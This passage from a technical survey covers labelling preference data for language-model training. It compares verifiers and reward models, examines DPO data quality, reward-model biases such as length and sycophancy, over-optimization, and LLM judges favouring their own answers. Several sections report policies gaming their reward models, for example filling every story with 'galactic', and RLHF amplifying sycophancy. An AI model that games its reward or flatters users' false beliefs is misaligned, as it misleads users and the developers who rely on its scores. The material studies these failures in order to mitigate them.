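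Single-answer accuracy also overstates how much worse the reward-model labels were in the first round. With one answer per GSM8K problem, the model trained on reward-model labels scored 48.7% and the one trained on gold labels scored 61.4%. When each model answered eight times and gave its most common answer, the scores were 70.0% and 72.9%. The model trained on reward-model labels could usually find the right answer, but not reliably on one attempt. A second round on reward-model labels cut its eight-answer score to 61.3%, while the gold-label model's score barely changed, at 72.6%.

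### Chat training that damaged maths

Lanchantin and colleagues found a larger contrast when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO. They labelled the maths pairs with Math-Verify. For chat, they took prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and used the reward model Athene-RM-8B to pair the best response with the worst. MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from the MATH test set, AMC23 is a school maths competition, and Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge to score answers to difficult user requests.

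| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 23.7% | 27.8 |
| Maths with a verifier | 58.7% | 32.9% | 34.9 |
| Chat with a reward model | 35.0% | 15.0% | 50.4 |
| Both, mixed in each batch | 57.3% | 31.7% | 57.1 |
| Maths first, then chat | 33.3% | 13.2% | 61.2 |
| Chat first, then maths | 54.7% | 30.4% | 62.3 |

(The study also reports AlpacaEval win rates, but the figures for the untrained and chat-only models differ between two of its tables.)

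The experiment can't show that reward-model labels damage mathematical ability, because the prompts changed along with the labels. A policy trained only on chat might get worse at maths even if every label were perfect. The chat-only run also reused 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes. The researchers kept the version of the model with the highest length-adjusted Athene score, so a version that had got worse at maths could still be chosen. To isolate the effect of the labels, they would have needed a run in which Athene labelled the maths problems.

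Both kinds of label worked better when the current policy wrote the responses. Offline DPO, which used pairs the starting model had written in advance, reached 53.7% on MATH500 and 38.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 58.7% and 50.4 for training on the current policy's responses. For maths, it was enough to update the response-writing model every 100 steps. How a developer collects the responses can therefore matter as much as who labels them, at least in chat, where switching to online training raised the score by more than offline training had.

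### Changing only the reward

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) have since reported the missing run in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same 5,000 MATH problems in the same order. One run used a verifier. The other used an 8-billion-parameter reward model that never saw the stored answers. It came from Skywork-Reward-V2, the benchmark-leading family of small reward models mentioned earlier. In a third run, the same reward model scored responses to 5,000 chat prompts. All three runs used PPO, so the rewards were scores given during training, not labels on stored pairs. AIME is a harder maths competition, and HumanEval tests short programs.

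| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 26.5 |
| Maths with a verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 64.2 |
| Maths with a reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 65.8 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 79.4 |

On maths, the reward model nearly matched the verifier. The one-point difference on MATH500 is smaller than the two-point difference between runs of another recipe in the study that used different random seeds. The verifier kept a small lead on AIME and on a second coding test. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B-Base, where the verifier led on MATH500 by 82.4% to 79.8% and the reward model led on AIME by 14.9% to 13.5%. No policy in this section's experiments has more than 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds for much larger ones.

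Training on chat with a reward model evidently doesn't always damage maths performance. Only 4.4% of the chat run's prompts were about mathematics or statistics, yet its MATH500 accuracy rose by almost 8 points, whereas accuracy fell by 12 points in the Lanchantin results. The chat run started from an untuned base model, but that isn't the whole explanation, because chat training also raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 43.6% to 47.2%. The two studies also differ in the reward model, the prompts, the number of passes over them and the training algorithm, and any of these could be responsible.

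Skywork's scores produced 88% of the verifier's improvement on MATH500, whereas ArmoRM's labels produced between 39% and 76% of the improvement from gold labels, depending on the dataset and base model. A better reward model could explain the difference, but the policies and training methods also changed. Llama-3 8B started at 14.5% on MATH, while Qwen3-4B-Base started at 71.6% on the MATH500 sample.

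There is also reason to doubt that the reward caused most of the improvement. Training on maths raised the HumanEval score by more than 22 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. Yin and colleagues checked that the maths gains came from fewer reasoning errors and not just tidier formatting, but they included no run with random or deliberately poor rewards. Without one, we can't tell how much of the shared improvement would have come from almost any reinforcement learning on this base model. If most of it would have, we can learn little from the near-tie about how well a reward model recognises correct maths.

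### When reward-model scores beat a verifier

A reward model can do better than a verifier that often fails to recognise right answers. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, compared the two on Qwen3-4B-Base, using a maths reward model called AceMath-7B-RM. They trained on 2,000 problems whose answers a rule-based checker could read easily, or on 2,000 whose answers came in more flexible forms. After a short round of fine-tuning, the model averaged 48.2% on four maths tests, and training changed that as follows:

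| Training problems | Verifier | Reward model | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3% | 56.4% | 62.0% |
| Hard to check | 47.4% | 55.1% | 56.8% |
| Half of each | 56.1% | 55.1% | 58.8% |

On the hard-to-check problems, training with the verifier made the model slightly worse. In a separate test on 750 responses to such problems, two versions of the Math-Verify checker missed 32% and 61% of the right answers. AceMath, with a low pass mark, missed only 8%, but about a third of the responses it accepted were wrong. Even noisy scores distinguish between responses, but if a verifier fails every response to a problem, the training method used here has nothing to compare, just as an empty pool gives no preference pair.

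When training started from OctoThinker-8B instead, the reward model was slightly ahead even on the easy-to-check problems, by 38.1% to 37.6%. The choice of verifier can matter more than the choice between a verifier and a reward model. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), training with Math-Verify raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score across several tests from 13.3% to 28.7% when most of the training answers were numbers. When the answers were matrices, sets or piecewise functions, the score rose to 16.3% with Math-Verify and to 31.8% when a large language model compared the answers instead.

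They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with a Skywork reward model, Math-Verify, or a 32-billion-parameter LLM judge that reasoned before scoring. The judge gave the best results on both maths and chat. The comparison was uneven, though, because the judge was four times the size of the reward model and the researchers had trained it on responses from the same policy.

For Nemotron-4, NVIDIA chose between ground-truth and reward-model labels based on whether a prompt came with a way to check responses. These results suggest that the choice should also depend on whether the verifier accepts most correct answers. If it doesn't, its label may not be more useful than the reward model's, even when the prompt has a stored answer.

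### Mixing verified and scored prompts

Most developers want a policy that is good at both maths and conversation, so they need both kinds of label. Mixing them worked well for Lanchantin and colleagues, whose mixed model scored only 1.4 points below the maths-only model on MATH500 and higher than the chat-only model on Arena-Hard. They suggest that verified training helps on Arena-Hard because some of its requests are about maths and code.

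The verifier added less in the Qwen experiments by Yin and colleagues, which used half maths and half chat prompts. Using a verifier for the maths half gave 81.0% on MATH500. Using the reward model for both halves gave 78.6% in one run and 80.6% in another, so the verifier's advantage may be noise. On AlpacaEval 2, the reward model alone scored higher, with 52.5% and 54.0% against 46.5% when the verifier was used for maths.

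The two studies also differ on whether maths or chat training should come first. In the Llama experiment, training on chat after maths erased the entire maths gain, while training on maths after chat kept most of both gains. In the Qwen experiment, either order kept the maths gain, and maths first gave the highest MATH500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run, 83.2%. Mixing maths and chat prompts in every batch is a safer default than either order, since neither study found that it caused serious damage.

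A developer can also apply both labels to the same response, as Tao and colleagues did for the "both combined" column. Responses that fail the verifier's check get rewards in a narrow band around 0, and those that pass get rewards in a narrow band around 1. The reward model's score determines only the position within each band. With a band of ±0.05, the best failing response gets 0.05 and the worst passing one gets 0.95, so a high reward-model score can't move a wrong answer above a right one. The method also gives more weight to problems on which the reward-model scores vary widely. Without that weighting, the easy-to-check result was 60.8% instead of 62.0%, still higher than with the verifier alone.

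Ranking the failing responses helped more than ranking the passing ones. This may be because some failures are right answers that the checker missed, or wrong answers with mostly sound working. A developer could apply the same idea to stored pairs by choosing the correct response that the reward model scores highest, instead of drawing one at random. Tao and colleagues tested only live rewards, so whether this would help DPO is unknown.

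### Whether the chosen response matters more

DPO trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and a label source may be better at finding good responses than bad ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* examines whether the preferred or the rejected response matters more. The experiments started from Tülu 3, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and used about 41,600 prompts, each with five responses ranked from best to worst.

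| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7% | 76.8% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 80.4% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 80.8% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 79.0% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 79.5% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 78.6% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 79.3% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added almost 11 points on AlpacaEval 2. Changing the rejected response moved the score by less than 3 points. On GSM8K, neither change made much difference. In another test, widening the score gap while keeping the chosen responses the same added only about 1 point on AlpacaEval 2.

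"Quality" here means the score from a Skywork reward model whose original version did poorly on individual human votes, so the experiment shows the value of a high *score* for the chosen response. An LLM judge measured most of the improvement. These results are reasonable evidence about how to make chat responses more appealing, but much weaker evidence about how to make them correct.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

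$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses from the reference model, this simplifies to $\pi_c$, so the policy ends up as good as the chosen responses. The researchers conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. But the limit depends on $\beta$. Suppose the rejected responses again come from the reference model and half of them are good, while 60% of the chosen responses are good. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives good responses 60% of the time. With the more usual $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10 and the best policy gives good responses 98% of the time. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but a small, consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses can in principle make a policy better than both sets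 of responses.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a similar result, also for Tülu 3. Across 21 preference datasets, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses strongly predicted how much the model improved, until the improvement plateaued. DPO improved the model even when the chosen responses came from models no stronger than the one being trained, whereas imitating those responses did not. Better chosen responses helped, but with quickly diminishing returns. Both papers find that widening an already wide gap adds little, but they disagree about whether the gap or the chosen response matters more before that point.

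The majority-vote experiments suggest that rejected responses matter for maths. Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B to imitate its majority answers, without any rejected responses. It reached 56.7% on GSM8K, compared with 62.6% when trained on unweighted preference pairs built from the same kind of vote.

An answer key guarantees that the chosen response reaches the right answer, but a response drawn at random from the correct ones may have clumsy working. A reward model can choose the best-written response, but that response may be wrong. If the chosen response does matter more than the rejected one, labelling wrong programs as chosen, the main error of unit tests, should do more harm than labelling right solutions as rejected, the main error of answer matching. Neither paper tested this directly. They varied how bad the rejected responses were, but didn't deliberately label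 a better response as rejected.

Human-written responses may make the best chosen responses, but training on preference pairs may then add little to supervised fine-tuning. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows mathematically that DPO's updates are nearly the same as those of supervised fine-tuning when the chosen responses are fixed, the current policy generates the rejected ones, and β is small. In the paper's experiment, which used high-scoring responses as the fixed chosen responses, DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reached 35.8%. Their GSM8K scores differed by 0.2 points.

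## Biases that a reward model passes into the labels

A reward model can learn to favour any feature that the winning responses in its training data had in common, even one that did not make them better. Length is the best-documented example. When a reward model with such a bias labels new pairs, the chosen responses have more of the favoured feature than the rejected ones, and a policy trained on those pairs produces more of it.

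### How a slight preference for length grows

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured length at each stage of training on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the labels came from upvotes on technical answers. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies to each message, with instructions meant to make one worse. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, then used PPO to train a policy on the reward model's scores.

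The correlations in the table are between length and score among eight responses to the same prompt. The two estimated rows follow from those correlations if lengths and scores have bell-shaped distributions.

| Stage | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins in the training data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Longer of two random responses scores higher (estimated) | 76% | 69% | 73% |
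| Chosen response is longer, highest against lowest of eight (estimated) | 96% | 89% | 95% |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's labellers preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one. But if a developer used a reward model trained on their labels to pair the best of eight responses with the worst, the chosen response would be longer in about 96% of pairs. PPO with this reward model more than doubled the length of the policy's answers, but Singhal and colleagues found that reward scores barely improved among answers of similar length.

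The bias grew because length is much easier to learn than quality. The reward models had low confidence on most of their training pairs. Their confident predictions mostly favoured the longer response, including many that were wrong.

Some of the extra length was probably useful, though. In another run, the researchers replaced the WebGPT reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. LLM judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. The judges may have liked length too, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer answers, and those won only 48% of the time, so training for length must also have changed what the answers contained.

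### From a score gap to a change in behaviour

The policy's shift depends on the size of the score gap and on what the policy already does. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. They start from the exact solution behind DPO. In the simplest case, every response that agrees with the user scores $\delta$ higher than every response that corrects the user. If the policy agreed with probability $p$ before training, its new probability $p'$ satisfies

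$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of only 0.2 multiplies the odds by 7.4. A policy that endorsed a false belief 20% of the time before training would endorse it 65% of the time afterwards, while one that started at 1% would reach only 7%. A policy that already gives the right answer reliably is therefore partly protected.

Scores vary among responses that agree with the user and among those that correct the user, and strong optimization gives the most weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing responses with very high scores can make a policy more sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average.

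The score gap comes from the preference data, though optimization can amplify it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human comparisons, which found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

### Testing one feature at a time

Ordinary responses are a poor test of a single feature, because a long response often has more lists and jargon too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses controlled pairs to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrites a response to add more of one feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The paper compares the two rewrites with each other, instead of comparing one with the original, so that side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

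For the compost prompt, the plain version might read "Mix two parts dry leaves with one part kitchen scraps." The vague version might read "Composting improves soil, reduces waste and supports plant health."

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature and took the majority view of three people on each pair. They then tested four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, and three commercial LLM judges. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. The reward models disagreed with it on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. The LLM judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

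The Skywork training data had a slight imbalance similar to WebGPT's. When only one response in a pair used jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. When only one had a list, the response with the list won 65.5% of the time.

The disagreement rate can reflect noise as well as bias. In pairs with a sycophantic version, the reward models picked that version slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. Two unbiased judges guessing at random would disagree on half, so much of that 40.6% could be noise.

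### Counterfactual pairs, and features that people really want

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned them on new pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it only to the rejected response. After fine-tuning, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The difference between how often models and people picked the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

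| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

The correction made things worse for lists because the original reward models already preferred lists about as often as people did. In the new pairs, the list is always in the rejected response, so training on them teaches a reward model to penalize lists rather than ignore them.

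Whether a preference counts as a bias depends on the standard used to judge it. For formatting, readers' preferences are almost the only standard, so a reward model that favours lists as often as readers do is not biased. A preference for length may also be partly legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more information. But if a user believes something false, an answer that agrees is wrong no matter how many labellers like it, so a reward model that copies human preferences accurately can still mislabel answers to those prompts. The useful test is to vary the feature while keeping correctness fixed, which is possible only for questions with known answers.

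### What one correction removed and what resisted it

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran tests of that kind on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 rankings, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they measured how often each model scored a right answer to a school maths problem above a wrong one, then repeated the test with the right answer padded to nearly three times its length.

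| Reward model | Concise right answer | Padded right answer | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but it gave longer answers higher scores. The newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a wrong answer above a correct but padded one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

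Whether a reward model favours longer or shorter responses also depends on the prompts. Across the varied questions in RewardBench 2, the same four newer models still tended to score longer responses higher, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. Perhaps the longer responses were better. Either way, a developer can't tell from a maths test whether a reward model will favour long answers on other topics.

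The study found four other biases:

- **Overconfidence:** Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a right answer cut the reward models' accuracy by 23 points on average. On multiple-choice maths, the four newer models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer to the direct version less than 6% of the time.
- **Answer order:** When a prompt listed several options, accuracy depended on where the right one appeared. (This is separate from the order of the two responses in a pair.)
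- **Sycophancy:** On questions that a reward model could answer correctly, a user's wrong suggestion made it prefer the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.
- **Model style:** Scores rose or fell with how typical a response was of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. This is broader than a preference for one's own text, because the style can belong to an unrelated model.

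Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining. Before its last layer produces a score, a reward model represents the response as a list of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged $h$ over responses with a feature and over responses without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$, and they subtracted the part of $h$ that lies along it:

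$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This worked well for hedging. Before correction, adding uncertainty to a right answer lowered accuracy by between 9 and 31 points, depending on the model. Afterwards, it lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for every model. Correction also closed most of the length gap in most models, as the table shows. Results for answer order were uneven. On multiple-choice maths, the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but the spread for the smallest Skywork model hardly changed. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the three corrections combined.

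The method failed to correct sycophancy because the reward models represented harmful and helpful agreement in much the same way. On multiple-choice maths, the correction reduced how often the AllenAI model followed a right suggestion from 96% to 28%, and increased how often it followed a wrong one from 76% to 89%. The researchers also expect model style to be hard to correct, because it is closely tied to content and varies with the prompt.

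### Scores that rise while quality falls

A bias in a reward model does more damage the harder a developer optimizes against the model. Over-optimization begins when real quality starts to fall while the score keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead and treated its score as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs with it, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and optimized policies for the proxy's score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

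Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point. The gold score followed one formula when the researchers picked the best of $n$ responses, and another when they used reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend on the method and on the reward model. In the first formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\gamma)$. The peak was higher for larger proxies and for proxies trained on more data, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalizing drift from the starting policy did no better than stopping early.

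Picking the best of five responses corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.8. Picking the best of 400 corresponds to 5.0, and picking the best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, corresponds to 10. Choosing a label from a handful of samples is therefore mild optimization, but training on the resulting pairs can push the policy much further.

As Gao and colleagues point out, ordinary scoring noise can't explain the fall in quality. In the earlier calculation, a fixed share of the winner's lead was error, so quality rose more slowly than the score but never dropped. One likely cause is that an optimized policy writes responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the reward model badly overrates some of them.

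DPO can also overoptimize, even though it never consults a reward model during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on pairs of summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. With the loosest limits on drift, the policy usually performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

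Stored pairs cover only a tiny fraction of the responses a policy could write. The DPO loss barely constrains the rest, so the policy can extend a pattern such as "longer is better" well beyond the examples. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, did this most. Adding a length correction to the loss didn't prevent the decline, so length wasn't the only feature involved.

These findings don't establish when a developer should stop training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the DPO loss was hardly related to the policy's win rate, so watching the loss won't help. The safest course is to save versions of the policy during training and compare their responses using a judge that wasn't used to label the pairs.

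### A current case of over-optimization

Current models still over-optimize. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with live scores to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model in two separate runs. One run trained it as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, and the other trained it to write short stories.

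The reward scores for the counselling model and the story writer both rose through 200 updates. On an outside benchmark, however, the counselling model peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37, and the story writer fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A labeller looking at a single pair would have no reason to object to "Okay", because it is harmless in one reply and the fault is visible only across many.

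### Balancing and limiting length

The simplest remedy is to remove the length difference from the pairs. LLM-jp-4's cap on the length ratio does this partially. Singhal and colleagues went further when training their reward models, dropping pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each length difference.

The results varied by dataset. On Stack, balancing cut the correlation between score and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The new policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and LLM judges preferred it to the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed.

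A developer could balance a policy's own triplets in the same way, but Singhal and colleagues didn't test that. A developer could also subtract a length penalty from the score. In their experiments, this often stopped PPO from raising the reward at all.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

When a length penalty does shorten responses, the policy may raise its reward in another way. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model and a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

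Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower. That would explain the extra confidence, but such a small rise may not account for a 15-point loss of accuracy. The shorter answers may also have left out intermediate steps that helped the model get the facts right.

The researchers also prove that developers cannot tell from any score on a fixed set of responses whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. To find out, developers have to optimize a policy on the corrected reward model, or at least use that model to select responses, and then measure other features too. The team reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out that the bias had moved.

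A bias test can also mislead when it pools responses to different prompts. One published length correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. The second measurement is the one that matters for labelling, because preference pairs compare responses to the same prompt.

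### Several reward models

Averaging several reward models reduces errors they don't share. In the earlier calculation, where quality and error have equal spreads, averaging four reward models with independent errors would cut error's share of the winner's lead from half to a fifth.

Averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't remove the biases they share. All five models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to hedged answers, and the four newer ones also gave lower scores to padded answers. Three of those four had the same training recipe. An ensemble of these models would give steadier scores but keep the shared biases. Fein and colleagues cite a similar conclusion by Eisenstein and colleagues, that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it.

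### Finding biases that nobody listed in advance

Most of these remedies require a developer to identify the bias first, and few developers would have thought to check for "galactic". *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one response above another. The researchers tested each reason by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. They counted the reason as confirmed if the scores moved as predicted both times. Even after the language model was trained on the results of such tests, fewer than half of its proposals passed. The researchers still used its findings to build counterfactual pairs, and report that fine-tuning reward models on these pairs made them harder to exploit.

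Baldo and colleagues tried a similar repair, and it failed. Their counselling run had given them a list of habits that the policy exploited and thousands of responses showing them. They used these to build about 15,000 new pairs in which the chosen response had none of the habits and the rejected one had at least one, and added them to the original set of roughly 30,000. The retrained reward model was about as accurate on test pairs as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%). But when they trained a policy on its scores, the benchmark result again rose and then fell. This policy exploited mostly different habits.

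Their alternative is to look for new habits during training. Every five updates, a language model reads 32 recent responses, sees which ones the reward model favoured, and may write one new penalty. A second model checks every response against the current list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. With these penalties, the counselling model peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80, and the story-writing model finished at 60.5, compared with 54.8 without them. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but the advantage held with two other graders.

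The penalties slowed the decline but did not stop it, and they can only target a habit after it has appeared. The same search might suit a stored dataset better, because before any training a developer could have a model compare the chosen and rejected responses and list what the chosen ones have in common. Baldo and colleagues tested only live training, so it is unknown how many habits this comparison would catch.

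## Do models favour their own answers when they judge?

Self-preference is a judge's bias towards its own answers. It differs from a bias towards long answers, which applies whoever wrote them. Self-preference matters for preference data because developers often use the same model, or closely related models, both to write responses and to label them.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) gives a testable definition of self-preference: a judge favours its own inferior answer more than it favours an equally inferior answer by another model. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer can't reveal this bias, because a strong model compared with a weak one should pick its own answer most of the time.

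### Deserved preference, ordinary error and bias

Suppose a judge model and another model both answer 100 problems like the railcard one, and exactly one of the two answers to each problem is correct. For each problem, the judge then picks the answer it rates higher.

| | Judge's own answer is right | Judge's own answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 70 | 30 |
| Judge picks its own answer | 66 | 18 |
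| Judge picks the rival's answer | 4 | 12 |

The judge picks its own answer 84 times, and that answer is right in 66 of those cases. The other 18 picks would each add a label error to a preference dataset. Subtracting the judge's 70 right answers from its 84 picks gives only 14 errors, because the four right answers it rejected cancel out four of the wrong picks.

The judge picked its own wrong answer in 18 of 30 cases, but this doesn't prove favouritism. The judge may have misread the railcard offer and calculated that four tickets cost £24, in which case it would pick £24 whoever wrote the answer.

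To find out, replace the judge's 30 wrong answers with wrong answers by a third model, and keep the rival's right answers. If the judge picks these stand-ins 15 times, or 50%, its self-preference is 10 percentage points and the rest is ordinary error. In symbols, let $s(a,b)$ be the probability that the judge votes for answer $a$ over answer $b$. Self-preference is the average of

$$\Delta = s(y_{\text{own}},\, y_{\text{rival}}) - s(y_{\text{stand-in}},\, y_{\text{rival}})$$

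over prompts where both the judge's answer and the stand-in are worse than the rival's.

A developer needs both numbers because 60% is the label error rate on those pairs, and 10 points is roughly what they could gain by switching to an equally capable judge that wrote neither answer.

### Recognising one's own text, or finding it probable

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provides the best-known early evidence. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles, and each model then chose between its own summaries and those of the others. When any two of these models judged each other, the win rates they gave themselves added up to more than the 100% they would have reached if they had agreed about quality.

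The researchers suspected that the models favoured their own summaries because they recognised them. GPT-4 could pick out its own with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, in a nearly linear relationship. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship.

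This is a correlation, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices, which could have moved both measures together. The judges were also unreliable. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%.

Another explanation doesn't require the judge to recognise its own writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to Wataoka and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that judges favour text to which they assign high probability. A model usually assigns high probability to its own writing, since it wrote by choosing likely words. On this account, a judge would also favour another model's answer if the wording were equally predictable, so hiding the author's name would make no difference.

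### How much of the preference is deserved

News summaries have no answer key, so the 2024 experiments couldn't separate bias from quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used three tests with known answers: MATH500, MBPP+ (short Python exercises) and MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge questions). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, seeing each pair in both orders.

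Most of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. On MATH500 problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama was correct 95% of the time. On the other two tests, the figures for these models ranged from 81% to 89%. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

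The harmful cases came from problems the judge had got wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B got a MATH500 problem wrong and the other model got it right, Qwen still picked its own answer 86% of the time. On MMLU, the figure was 73%. Larger models tended to do this more than smaller ones, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

By definition, a judge can wrongly favour its own answer only when that answer is worse. The size of the rates is informative, but Chen and colleagues didn't check how often the same judges would have picked a wrong answer from another source to the same problems, so their figures have the same problem as the 60% in the example above.

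### What is left after the control

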